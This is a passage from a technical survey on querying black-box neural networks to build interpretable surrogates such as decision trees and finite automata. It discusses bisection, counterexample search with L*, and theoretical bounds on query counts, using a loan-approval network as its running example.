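$$\text{Fid}_D(g) = 1 - \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,x \in \Delta\,]$$

With two classes, the edges of $\Delta$ always consist of pieces of the two boundaries, because entering or leaving the region changes exactly one model's answer. Much of the region may still be far from the surrogate's boundary. For example, the network approves applicants under 25 with large debts, while the tree refuses them. The tree is just as confident in refusing older applicants with large debts, so its boundary does not separate the two groups, and uncertainty sampling does not favor queries there. The network's boundary does separate them, but where the tree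 has already placed a threshold correctly, the two boundaries coincide and more queries will find nothing to correct.

*Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle* (Ghose and Ravindran, 2019) gives an example in which a querying loop settles on the wrong boundary. The data lie on a line, with a block of 45% at each end, and the classifier may use only one threshold. The first few random queries almost certainly come from the two blocks, so the loop puts its threshold halfway between them. It then queries near that threshold, gets labels that seem to confirm it, and stays there. This threshold misclassifies 5% of the data, while the best one misclassifies 2.5%. A more powerful model trained on all the labels is uncertain at three places on the line, one for each change of label, and the loop never finds two of them.

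The three targets also take different numbers of queries to find. The auditor can compute the surrogate's boundary without any queries. Each point on the network's boundary takes several queries to locate. Checking whether a given applicant is in $\Delta$ takes one query, but the auditor doesn't know beforehand which applicants to check.

### Bisecting towards the network's boundary

The simplest boundary search needs one applicant whom the network refuses and one whom it approves. It then works as follows:

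1. Query the midpoint of the segment between the two applicants.
2. Replace whichever applicant got the same answer as the midpoint.
3. Repeat with the shorter segment.

Each query halves the segment, so after $k$ queries its length is $2^{-k}$ of the original. Ten queries locate a crossing to within 1/1024 of the original length. If the two applicants differ only in income, at 12,000 and 32,480, ten queries narrow the crossing to an income range of 20. At ten queries each, 10,000 queries can locate 1,000 crossings this precisely. The auditor can run all 1,000 searches in parallel in ten batches, which suits a hosted service that limits the number of requests.

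Real applicants usually differ in many columns, and the midpoint averages all of them. This works for income and age but not for categories such as renting and owning a home, which have no midpoint. The auditor can pair applicants who share the same categories, or switch categories one at a time. Some midpoints will also describe implausible people, so the search may precisely locate a boundary at a point that matches no real applicant.

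Bisection always finds a boundary crossing when the two ends of a segment have different answers, but it finds only one. If the segment crosses the boundary three times, bisection misses two of the crossings. A segment with the same answer at both ends may also cross the boundary twice, which the two answers would not reveal. Bisection can therefore easily miss a small pocket of approvals inside a large area of refusals. If the pocket holds one in 100,000 applicants, only about one random pair in 50,000 includes an applicant from it. Bisection can precisely locate a boundary that earlier queries have revealed, but it is a poor way to discover new ones.

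An auditor who has the network's weights can also use gradients, which show how the output changes when each column changes slightly. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes an earlier algorithm, HypInv, that moves a training example to the decision boundary by following gradients. Let $z(x)$ be the network's score before it becomes a probability, so that $z(x) = 0$ on the boundary. One standard step is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \frac{z(x)}{\lVert \nabla z(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla z(x)$$

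A ReLU network's score is linear within each of its regions, so a gradient step that stays within one region lands exactly on the boundary. Bisection and gradient steps therefore work well together. A few rounds of bisection bring the point close to the boundary, and one or two gradient steps then reach it. Without the weights, the auditor can estimate the gradient by changing each column slightly, but this takes 20 extra queries per step for the lender's 20 columns and works only if the queries return probabilities.

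The gradient at a boundary point also gives the direction the boundary faces, so the point and gradient together define a flat surface, or hyperplane, that approximates the boundary nearby. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes HypInv's rules as combinations of such hyperplanes joined by "and" and "or". OSRE searches for the boundary along one column at a time, according to *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011). The crossings it finds translate directly into conditions such as "income above 22,000", which are easier to read than hyperplanes but describe a slanted boundary less well.

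### Why boundary points can mislead a tree

Suppose incomes range evenly from 0 to 50,000 and debts from 0 to 20,000, and the network refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income. After rescaling, the applicants fill a square and the boundary is its diagonal. Each leaf of the auditor's tree is a rectangle. A leaf that contains a fraction $a$ of the diagonal gives the wrong answer on at least $a^2/2$ of the square, because it must give one answer to applicants on both sides. The total is smallest when the leaves share the diagonal equally, so a tree with $L$ leaves disagrees with the network on at least

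$$L \cdot \frac{(1/L)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2L}$$

of applicants. With 16 leaves, that is 3.1%. Halving the error takes twice as many leaves, and a tree that spends all its leaves on this staircase has none left for the other 18 columns. A linear formula with two terms, debt and income, would reproduce the boundary exactly.

Concentrating queries on the boundary does not help the tree here and may make it worse. Most tree programs choose one question at a time, picking the one that most reduces the entropy of the answers. If the applicants are spread over the whole square, the network refuses three quarters of those who earn less than 25,000 and one quarter of those who earn more. Asking about that threshold reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.81. Suppose the auditor instead fits the tree to 1,000 bisected pairs, each with one approved and one refused applicant who are almost identical. Half the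 applicants on each side of the threshold are then refused, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. The same is true of any other question about income or debt alone. The program therefore has almost no basis for choosing its first question, even though every pair marks the boundary accurately.

If the network's boundary were a single income threshold at 22,000, the same kind of pairs would be very useful, because one question would separate all of them. Boundary queries suit surrogates that can match the boundary's direction. Copying a network into another network largely avoids the difficulty, since the copy can follow a slanted line. A tree needs ordinary applicants as well as boundary pairs, and the auditor has to decide how many of each to include.

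### Using the network's own confidence

Ghose and Ravindran made that decision by optimisation. They start by training a powerful model, which they call the oracle, and use its probabilities to choose training data for a small model. Each training example gets a margin score:

$$u(x) = 1 - \big(p_1(x) - p_2(x)\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the oracle's two highest class probabilities, whereas ordinary margin sampling uses the surrogate's. For the lender's network, a refusal probability of 0.51 gives a score of 0.98 and a refusal probability of 0.99 gives 0.02. The auditor can therefore use the network's confidence to find applicants near the boundary, without bisecting. Ghose and Ravindran wanted a near tie between two classes to score highly even when there are 26 classes, so they preferred the margin to entropy, which is highest only when all the classes are equally likely.

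They did not assume that the highest scores mark the best training examples. Instead, they let a program learn how often to sample each level of uncertainty. It describes the sampling rate with a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Five parameters control the mixture. A sixth sets the sample size, and a seventh sets the fraction of the sample that comes uniformly from the original training data. The number of parameters stays at seven however many columns the data have. The program then repeats four steps:

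1. An optimiser proposes values for the seven parameters.
2. The program draws a training sample with those values, allowing repeats.
3. It fits a small model of a fixed size to the sample.
4. It measures the model's F1 score on validation data, and the optimiser uses the result to choose the next values.

The F1 score for a class combines the share of the class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Ghose and Ravindran averaged this score over classes, so that poor results on a small class would lower the average as much as poor results on a large one. At the end, the program keeps the model with the best validation score and tests it once on separate data.

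Ghose and Ravindran tried the method on 13 datasets of 10,000 rows each, with boosted trees and random forests as oracles. The small models were decision trees of depth up to 15 and linear models with up to 15 terms. For trees of depth four, the auditor's size, using the boosted oracle raised F1 by 52% on a dataset of motor faults and by 34% on one of printed letters, but by less than 5% on more than half of the datasets. These gains are relative to the same kind of model trained on the original data, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 would count as 50%. They were usually largest for the smallest models and shrank towards zero as the models grew. The method could also fall back on the original data, and the lowest reported gain is zero, so the figures could not have shown any harm.

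For an auditor, Ghose and Ravindran's most useful comparison is between their learned mixture and a rule that samples only the most uncertain examples. The rule ranks the training data by the oracle's uncertainty, adds the ten highest-scoring examples at a time, and refits the small model after each addition. When it has used all the data, it keeps the model with the best validation score. It does not get stuck like the loop on the line, because the oracle has seen every label. The mixture still did better for linear models on 74% of the combinations of dataset and model size with the boosted oracle and 72% with the random forest. For trees the result was closer, at 52% and 61%, with ties counting against the mixture. Taking the better of the two oracles for each model size raises these figures to 91% for linear models and 73% for trees, but it gives the mixture two chances to win.

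The learned mixtures generally included both very certain and very uncertain examples. This fits the calculation for the slanted boundary, where a tree program learned almost nothing from boundary pairs alone and needed applicants from the interior to choose its first questions. However, the best mixture varied between datasets, and on some it consisted almost entirely of uncertain examples, so an auditor would have to tune the proportion against a validation set.

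Ghose and Ravindran think the gains arise because programs for fitting small models use heuristics that often miss the best model of a given size, and a different training sample can lead the program to a better one. If so, a program that always found the tree with the highest fidelity on its training data would need only a large sample from $D$, and oversampling the boundary could only distort its result. An auditor with a modest tree program and almost unlimited queries might therefore gain as much from switching to a better program as from changing the sample.

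These results all concern accuracy, because Ghose and Ravindran used true labels both to train and to test the small models. An auditor could use the same procedure to tune for fidelity by replacing the labels with the network's answers, but the size of the gain might be quite different.

In one experiment, the oracle was a recurrent neural network that read surnames letter by letter and predicted which of 18 nationalities each came from. The small model was a tree that split names by whether they contained certain groups of up to three letters. At depth three, the method raised the tree's F1 by 83%. The original tree in effect classified a name as Polish if it contained "k" and no "v". This rule caught 86% of Polish names, but only 3% of the names it selected were Polish. The new tree's rule required "ski" and no "b" or "kin". It caught 21% of Polish names, and 25% of the names it selected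 were Polish. Most of the others were Russian. The new rule is more sensible, but the experiment doesn't show whether it describes the network any better.

### Searching for the largest gap

Confidence scores show where the network's boundary is, but the auditor has to compare the two models' predictions to find where the tree is wrong.

The obvious way to find disagreements between the tree and the network is to query random applicants. If fidelity is 90%, 10,000 queries will find about 1,000 disagreements. The auditor should not refit the tree to those alone, because the tree's current answer is wrong for all of them, and the new tree might reverse answers that are right for most applicants. The auditor should keep the 9,000 agreements too, since they have already been queried, but the training set is then just 10,000 random queries. Direct comparison improves on random querying only if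 it finds disagreements at a higher rate or finds more important ones.

Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Black-Box Models Using Interpretable Surrogates*, do this with an optimiser. They search for the input at which a decision tree and the model it imitates differ most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, |f(x) - g(x)|$$

One method uses Bayesian optimisation, a way to maximise a function that is slow to evaluate, to search for the input where the tree and the network differ most. It then draws new samples around that input, labels them with the network and refits the tree. The search fits a statistical model to the gaps measured so far to estimate the gap $\mu(x)$ at every untested input and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that estimate. A common rule is to test the input with the largest $\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$ next, where a higher $\kappa$ favours unexplored areas.

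Suppose the network gives an applicant a default probability of 0.90 and the tree predicts 0.30. The optimiser can use the gap of 0.60 as a reason to test similar applicants. If the network returns only labels, every gap is either 0 or 1, so applicants on whom the models almost disagree have the same gap as those on whom they confidently agree. Trees also make the search harder because their predictions jump at the edge of each leaf, while Bayesian optimisation usually relies on a statistical model in which the gap varies smoothly.

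The largest gap may also matter less than a smaller, more common one. Suppose a gap of 0.60 affects 0.1% of applicants and a gap of 0.10 affects 30%. The large gap contributes $0.60^2 \times 0.001 = 0.00036$ to the mean squared error, and the small one contributes $0.10^2 \times 0.30 = 0.003$, about eight times as much. A search for the maximum will always select the large gap. It may also select combinations of values that no applicant has, where neither model's predictions are very reliable. Multiplying the gap by an estimate of how common each input is would counter both problems. Another option is to learn from earlier answers which regions contain many disagreements, and to sample throughout those regions.

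A fair test would compare the result with a tree fitted to as many random queries as the method used in total, including those the optimiser used to find each maximum. The new samples also lie close together, so they may be less informative than the same number of random queries.

### Counterexamples for automata

Direct comparison is most developed for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a vector, called the hidden state, after each symbol. Suppose the lender has a second network that reads each customer's repayment record as a string, with 1 for a payment and 0 for a missed payment, and accepts customers who have never missed three in a row. A natural surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string and accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state. Four states are enough here: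 no recent miss, one miss, two consecutive misses, and rejected.

The L\* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns such an automaton from two kinds of question. A membership query is an ordinary query to the network, asking whether it accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the answer includes a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network differ.

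L\* finds the states by testing which endings can follow each string. The records "0" and "00" are both accepted. With another missed payment, the first becomes "00", which is accepted, and the second becomes "000", which is rejected. The two records must therefore lead to different states. The algorithm keeps a table of beginnings and endings, and treats beginnings as the same state until an ending separates them. Once every state has a known successor for every symbol, it proposes an automaton. A counterexample adds a new ending to the table, which splits at least one state.

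A network can answer membership queries, but no practical method can answer equivalence queries about it exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the answer with a second automaton, built from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into cells and treat each cell as one state, beginning with a single cell. Their program then explores this rough automaton and the one from L\* in parallel. When the two conflict, at least one of them must be wrong about some string, and the program asks the network which:

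- If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and goes back to L\*.
- If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits the cell that caused the error and starts exploring again.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the search checks it against the network. But the search can miss errors, since the two automata may agree with each other and both differ from the network. It also needs the network's hidden states, so an auditor who sees only the network's outputs can't use it.

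Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets. The strings could also contain any of 26 letters, and the training strings had brackets nested up to 11 deep. Both methods used L\* and had 400 seconds. The automata from their search agreed with the two networks on 99.98% of the training strings, while those from random sampling agreed on 87.12% and 94.19%. The automata from their search reached a nesting depth of eight, compared with two and three for random sampling.

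The difference is large, but the random strings were a weak baseline. With 28 symbols, a random string of length four is "(())" only once in about 615,000 draws. Weiss and colleagues measured agreement on the training strings, which came from a program that built balanced strings and then slightly altered some of them. Random queries generated the same way would have contained deep nesting from the start. The experiment shows that guided search beats uniform random strings on a task where such strings are almost never informative, but it does not compare guided search with random queries from a more sensible distribution.

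Later comparisons were less favourable to the hidden-state search. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for counterexamples by using the current automaton as a map. Their tests revisit its known states and try new continuations from there, which requires only the network's answers. In a doctoral thesis, Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, compared this guided testing with the hidden-state search and with random sampling. The random method uses a rule that sets the number of test strings in round $t$:

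$$m_t = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + t \ln 2\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 369 strings in the first round and 993 in the tenth. If the automaton and the network agree on all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that fidelity is at least 99% on the distribution the strings were drawn from.

The networks had learned the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s. The fourth is the repayment rule. Each method had 500 seconds, and the final automata had these numbers of states:

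| Language | Hidden-state search | Random sampling | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2. Repetitions of "10" | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3. No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4. No "000" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6. Difference between the counts divisible by three | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7. 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 2 | 5 | 33 |

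L\* adds states only when the network's outputs require them, so Muškardin treats a larger automaton as a closer match. By this measure, random sampling did better than the hidden-state search on four of the seven languages and worse on one. With only two symbols in the alphabet, random strings are much more likely to be informative than they were in the bracket experiment. Guided testing found at least as many states as the other methods on every language. It also found counterexamples to automata that the other methods had accepted as final, as Muškardin and colleagues had reported in 2022.

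*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) reduces the number of queries by letting the user supply rules about which strings are equivalent, so that the algorithm can infer some answers without asking. For the bracket networks, a user might advise that letters make no difference, which is true of the language but perhaps not of the network. One of the last counterexamples that Weiss and colleagues found was an unbalanced string that contained a letter, and the network wrongly accepted it. Advice that describes the intended task could therefore hide the errors that an auditor wants to find.

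Other recent methods don't search for counterexamples. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds an automaton from the hidden states by recording the state after each sequence and tracking which state each new symbol leads to. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and is designed for very large or infinite sets of symbols. L\* tries every symbol from every state, so it can't handle an infinite set without first grouping the symbols.

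### When a counterexample improves fidelity

An automaton with 4,953 states is too large for anyone to read, and it may not match its network noticeably better than one with five. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) describe their winning entry in TAYSIR, a competition to extract simple models from trained networks. For one network, an 18-state automaton disagreed on only 0.0002% of the hidden test strings, or one in 500,000. A stronger search found many more counterexamples, and adding them made the automaton much larger. For another, increasing the automaton from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error from 0.12% to 0.075%.

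Those 7,508 extra states raised fidelity by less than 0.05 percentage points. Counterexample search looks for any difference between the two models, however rare, while fidelity weights each difference by how often it occurs under $D$. Correcting counterexamples therefore raises fidelity early on, when the automaton is wrong about common strings, but adds little once the remaining errors are rare. L\* makes this worse because it has to account for every counterexample it receives, whereas a tree of fixed depth can ignore a rare one. Weiss and colleagues also found that long counterexamples often enlarged the automaton greatly without improving it elsewhere, so their program always returns the shortest one available.

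Rare differences are more valuable to an auditor who is looking for faults. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks each automaton that L\* proposes against a specification of what the network should do, and then checks any violation on the network itself. This found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling did. Weiss and colleagues ran their search on a network that recognised simple email addresses and had made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no "@" sign. But the same run produced a poor surrogate, which after about three minutes had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

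## What theory proves about the number of queries

For several simple kinds of surrogate, theorists have proved how many queries are sufficient and how many are necessary. These numbers depend mainly on whether the surrogate can match the network exactly. If it can, choosing the queries may reduce the number needed from thousands to ten. A small tree usually can't match the network exactly, and then the provable savings are much smaller and some querying rules settle permanently on a poor surrogate.

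### Finding one threshold

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network returns 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The surrogate is also a single threshold, so it can match the network exactly. Ten bisection queries narrow the interval that contains the network's threshold to a width of 1/1024, just under 0.001.

With random querying, the auditor has to wait for an input to land close to the threshold. Each query has a probability of 0.001 of landing within 0.001 of it on a given side. To be 95% confident that at least one of $n$ queries does so, the auditor needs

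$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

or about 3,000 queries. For a precision of one in a million, bisection takes 20 queries and random querying about 3 million.

The contrast is smaller if the auditor cares only about average error. If the auditor sets the surrogate's threshold midway between the two closest queries with different answers, an average error of 0.001 takes about 500 random queries or eight bisection queries. Either way, using fewer queries matters mostly when the network is slow or the auditor needs extreme precision.

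### Intervals and slanted lines

Making the surrogate slightly richer can remove the whole advantage of choosing queries. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider a network that returns 1 only between two thresholds. If it returns 1 on just one of 1,000 possible inputs, each answer of 0 rules out a single input, so in the worst case the auditor has to try nearly all of them, and inventing new inputs doesn't help. The auditor's tree can represent an interval by splitting twice on the same column, so this worst case applies to it too.

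Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman acknowledge that such lower bounds are common for trees of limited depth but argue that they need careful interpretation. They prove that active querying still helps in the limit, often exponentially. An interval of width 0.05 shows how both results can hold. About 60 random queries give a 95% chance of hitting the interval, and about 20 more locate both ends to within 0.001 by bisection. Locating the ends more precisely requires only more bisection queries. The number of random queries needed to find the interval depends on its width, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand.

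Wang and Dughmi cite a 2015 theorem by Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang that choosing queries from a pool allows exponential savings for every input distribution exactly when a quantity called the star number is finite. To define it, take one surrogate and a set of inputs such that, for each input, some other surrogate gives a different answer on that input and the same answers on the rest of the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. It is two for thresholds, because moving a threshold can change the answer on one input alone only if that input is the nearest on its side. For intervals it is infinite.

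Linear surrogates with two or more columns also have an infinite star number, but query synthesis helps here. If the pool lies along a convex curve, a straight line can separate any one point from the rest, so finding that point is as hard as finding the single 1 above. An auditor who can query points off the curve can locate the line itself, using a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

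Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, gives two conditions for a pool to be nearly as good as synthesis for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The inputs must have zero probability of lying on any given hyperplane through the origin. For every direction, there must also be some probability that an input points in or near that direction or its opposite. If either condition fails, there are distributions on which even an unlimited pool requires on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels to reach an error of $\epsilon$, compared with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for synthesis.

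The lender's data would probably fail the first condition. If a yes-or-no column uses 0 for "no", every row with a "no" lies on a hyperplane through the origin. Even when both conditions hold, the number of pool inputs that Sharma's method inspects grows exponentially with the number of columns. An auditor with a linear surrogate therefore has a theoretical reason to synthesize queries, provided that the network is also linear.

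### The query-by-committee guarantee

The best-known guarantee for committees comes from Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. Their algorithm draws a fresh committee of two for each random input and stops after a long enough run of inputs on which the two agree. Besides the usual assumptions of query by committee (noise-free answers, a perfect surrogate and random draws from the version space), the proof needs these:

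- The matching surrogate comes from a known probability distribution over surrogates, which the program also uses for its draws. A roughly correct distribution is enough.
- The surrogates have a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.
- Each query yields at least $g$ bits of information on average, whatever the earlier answers were.

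Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm reaches an error below $\epsilon$ after inspecting fewer than $m_0$ inputs and querying fewer than $n_0$ of them, where

$$m_0 = \max\left(\frac{4d}{e\delta},\; \frac{160(d+1)}{g\epsilon}\,\max\left(6,\; \ln\frac{80(d+1)}{\epsilon\delta^2 g}\right)^2\right)$$

$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

The number of inputs inspected grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$, but the number of queries grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For a single threshold, $d$ is 1 and $g$ is about 0.84 bits. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's limits are about 550 queries and 125 million inspected inputs. The query limit is loose, since bisection solves the same problem in ten queries, but it grows slowly. Making $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller raises it only to about 730.

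High information gain does not by itself guarantee a low error. Suppose the lender offers personal loans and car loans, and the network applies a separate income threshold to each. A program that always halves the range of possible personal-loan thresholds gains a full bit from every query but learns nothing about car loans. Query by committee avoids this by drawing applicants at random. Once it has narrowed down the personal-loan threshold, its two surrogates rarely disagree about personal loans, so most of its queries concern car loans.

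Freund and colleagues proved that $g$ stays above a fixed minimum for some linear classifiers with nearly uniform inputs. For ordinary linear classifiers, their lower bound on $g$ can shrink exponentially as the number of columns grows, unless earlier random queries have determined the boundary's direction quite closely. They proved nothing comparable for trees and left open the case in which no surrogate matches the network perfectly.

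### The disagreement coefficient

Later work mostly uses the disagreement coefficient to measure how difficult active querying is. Suppose the auditor has ruled out every surrogate except those that differ from the network on at most 1% of inputs. Those surrogates may make their errors on different inputs, so the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree may be much larger than 1%, and the coefficient measures how much larger.

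Let $B(h,r)$ be the set of surrogates that differ from $h$ on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs. Let $\mathrm{DIS}(V)$ be the set of inputs on which at least two surrogates in $V$ disagree. Then

$$\theta = \sup_{r > \epsilon}\; \frac{\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h,r))\,]}{r}$$

where $h$ is the surrogate that matches the network. For a threshold in the middle of the range, $\theta$ is 2. Thresholds within 0.01 of the right one disagree only on the 0.01 to either side of it, which is 2% of inputs. The auditor can then skip the other 98%, because the surviving surrogates all give the same answer there.

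For intervals, suppose the network returns 0 everywhere. Every input belongs to some interval of width 0.01, so at every input some of the surviving surrogates disagree. The coefficient is then 100 at $r = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $r$ shrinks.

CAL, a simple algorithm named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, queries only the inputs on which surviving surrogates disagree. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it takes about $\theta d$ queries to halve the remaining error, so the total is about $\theta d \log(1/\epsilon)$. The saving disappears when $\theta$ is close to $1/\epsilon$.

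*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bounds on $\theta$ for trees. For $n$ inputs and trees of depth $k$, $\theta$ is at most of order $(\ln n)^k$ if no path through the tree tests the same column twice and the inputs form a regular grid. If trees can reuse a column, $\theta$ is at least of order $n^{1/c}$, where $c$ is the number of columns. If the inputs lie along a diagonal line instead of a grid, $\theta$ can be as large as $n$.

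Real lending data violate the grid condition, since income, age and years in a job rise together. Even on a perfect grid, the limit is too high to help the auditor in practice. For depth four, the limit includes a term of order $(\ln n)^{10}$. With 50,000 inputs, that term is about 22 billion, far more than the 50,000 queries needed to query every input. The term falls below $n$ only when $n$ exceeds about $3 \times 10^{15}$. Because the limit covers the worst case, a good querying rule may need far fewer queries on a particular network, but the theorem gives the auditor no reason to expect that.

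### When no threshold fits

Suppose again that inputs range evenly from 0 to 1, but the network returns 1 on two intervals, from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.9 to 1. The surrogate still has only one threshold and returns 1 above it, so no threshold can match this network.

Bisection starts at 0.5, where the network returns 1, so the search for the threshold continues below 0.5. The next three queries, at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, return 0, and the fifth, at 0.46875, returns 1. The search converges to 0.45, and the surrogate matches every answer. But the surrogate is wrong on everything from 0.55 to 0.9, which is 35% of inputs, so its fidelity is 65%, compared with 80% for a surrogate that always returns 0.

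The best threshold is 0.9. It is wrong only between 0.45 and 0.55, so its fidelity is 90%. The first query, at 0.5, contradicts it, because the network returns 1 and this surrogate returns 0. When some surrogate is perfect, a single contradiction is enough to discard a candidate. Here no surrogate is perfect, so the same rule discards the best candidate after the first query, and further queries cannot restore it.

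The outcome depends on where bisection starts. If the first query had been at 0.6, the network would have returned 0, and the search would have moved up and settled at 0.9. A hundred random queries would also almost always rank 0.9 above 0.45, though they would locate it less precisely.

Suppose the inputs later become evenly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold at 0.45 is wrong only between 0.55 and 0.6, a quarter of the new range. The threshold at 0.9 returns 0 for every input in the new range and is wrong on half of them.

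| Surrogate | Fidelity, inputs from 0 to 1 | Fidelity, inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.45 | 65% | 75% |
| Threshold at 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Always 0 | 80% | 50% |

The ranking reverses, and 0.45 is the best threshold for the new inputs. Bisection made nearly all its queries close to 0.45, so in effect it fitted the surrogate to a narrow range that happened to resemble the new one. If the inputs had moved to between 0.6 and 0.8, the threshold at 0.45 would have been wrong on all of them.

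### Lower bounds for imperfect surrogates

A better algorithm can avoid the trap at 0.45, but no algorithm can restore the exponential saving in general. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that in some cases any learner needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels to come within $\epsilon$ of the best surrogate. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, point out that this holds even when the labels have no noise and there are only two candidate surrogates.

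An example shows why noiseless answers don't help. Suppose the auditor has narrowed the choice to two trees that differ only on one group, which makes up 20% of applicants. One tree refuses the whole group and the other approves it. The network refuses either 52% or 48% of the group, in a pattern too complicated for the auditor to predict. Asking the network about the same applicant twice gives the same answer, but its answer for a new applicant in the group is as uncertain to the auditor as the toss of a slightly biased coin. The auditor needs about 1,700 queries within the group to pick the better tree with 95% confidence. If the two possible refusal rates were 50.2% and 49.8%, the auditor would need about 170,000.

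Choosing queries still reduces the number needed here, from about 8,500 with random querying to 1,700, because only one in five random applicants belongs to the group. This saving is a constant factor, set by the share of applicants on whom the two trees differ.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove a more general bound. Let $\eta$ be the error of the best surrogate and $d$ the VC dimension. For some distributions, any active learner that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best surrogate must make at least on the order of

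$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

queries, while the corresponding bound for random querying is $d\eta/\epsilon^2$. Their proof uses labels that vary at random for the same input. A network's answers don't vary, but a group of applicants whom the surrogate can't tell apart can take the place of each noisy input, as in the example of the two trees.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' formula for the VC dimension of trees gives about 112 for depth four and 20 columns. Suppose the auditor's best tree has a fidelity of 90%, so $\eta$ is 0.1, and the auditor wants to come within one percentage point of that fidelity. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are 11,200 active queries and 112,000 random ones. If the best tree had a fidelity of only 70%, the bounds would be about 101,000 and 336,000. The advantage of active querying falls from tenfold to about threefold, so it can save less when the surrogate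 fits poorly.

These bounds apply to the hardest networks. If the network separated the group with a slanted line, the auditor could locate the line with a few dozen bisections and estimate how many applicants lie on each side. The bounds also assume an unlimited supply of new inputs. If the pool contains only 1,000 members of the group, the auditor can query all of them and count.

Query synthesis has a related weakness when one answer is rare. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies this case for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. If the network is exactly linear, an auditor can find the rare answer quickly by querying extreme inputs, such as an applicant with no income and very large debts. With even a little noise, the auditor may need almost $1/p$ queries to see one example of an answer with probability $p$, or about 100 if the network refuses 1% of applicants.

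### Positive results since 2025

Until recently, general guarantees for imperfect surrogates multiplied the leading term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, which for trees could cancel the whole advantage of active querying. Hanneke (2025) removes this extra factor in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proving that the leading term for the best active algorithm is always smaller than for random querying, by a factor proportional to $\eta$. The result covers trees of any fixed depth, without conditions on columns or grids. A saving of roughly $\eta$ is therefore achievable and, in the worst case, the most the auditor can get once $\epsilon$ is small.

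For a single threshold, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give a practical algorithm that doesn't assume a perfect fit:

1. Query a random sample from the range of thresholds still under consideration.
2. Estimate upper and lower limits for the error of each threshold, and discard any whose lower limit exceeds another's upper limit.
3. If the range has at least halved, return to step 1.
4. If it hasn't, take one larger random sample from the range and choose the threshold that does best on it.

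Step 4 works because, if a range fails to halve, even the best threshold makes many errors there. A moderately accurate estimate is then enough to get within a small percentage of the best threshold's error.

On the network with two intervals, the algorithm avoids the trap because its first round samples at random from the whole range from 0 to 1. With limits no more than 1/16 apart, this round discards every threshold below about 0.78. Above that point, the network has a single clean threshold at 0.9, so the later rounds work almost like bisection. To bring the error within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the best, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ queries in its final step, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor. This agrees with the earlier bound, since replacing $\epsilon$ by $\epsilon\eta$ in $\eta^2/\epsilon^2$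 also gives $1/\epsilon^2$.

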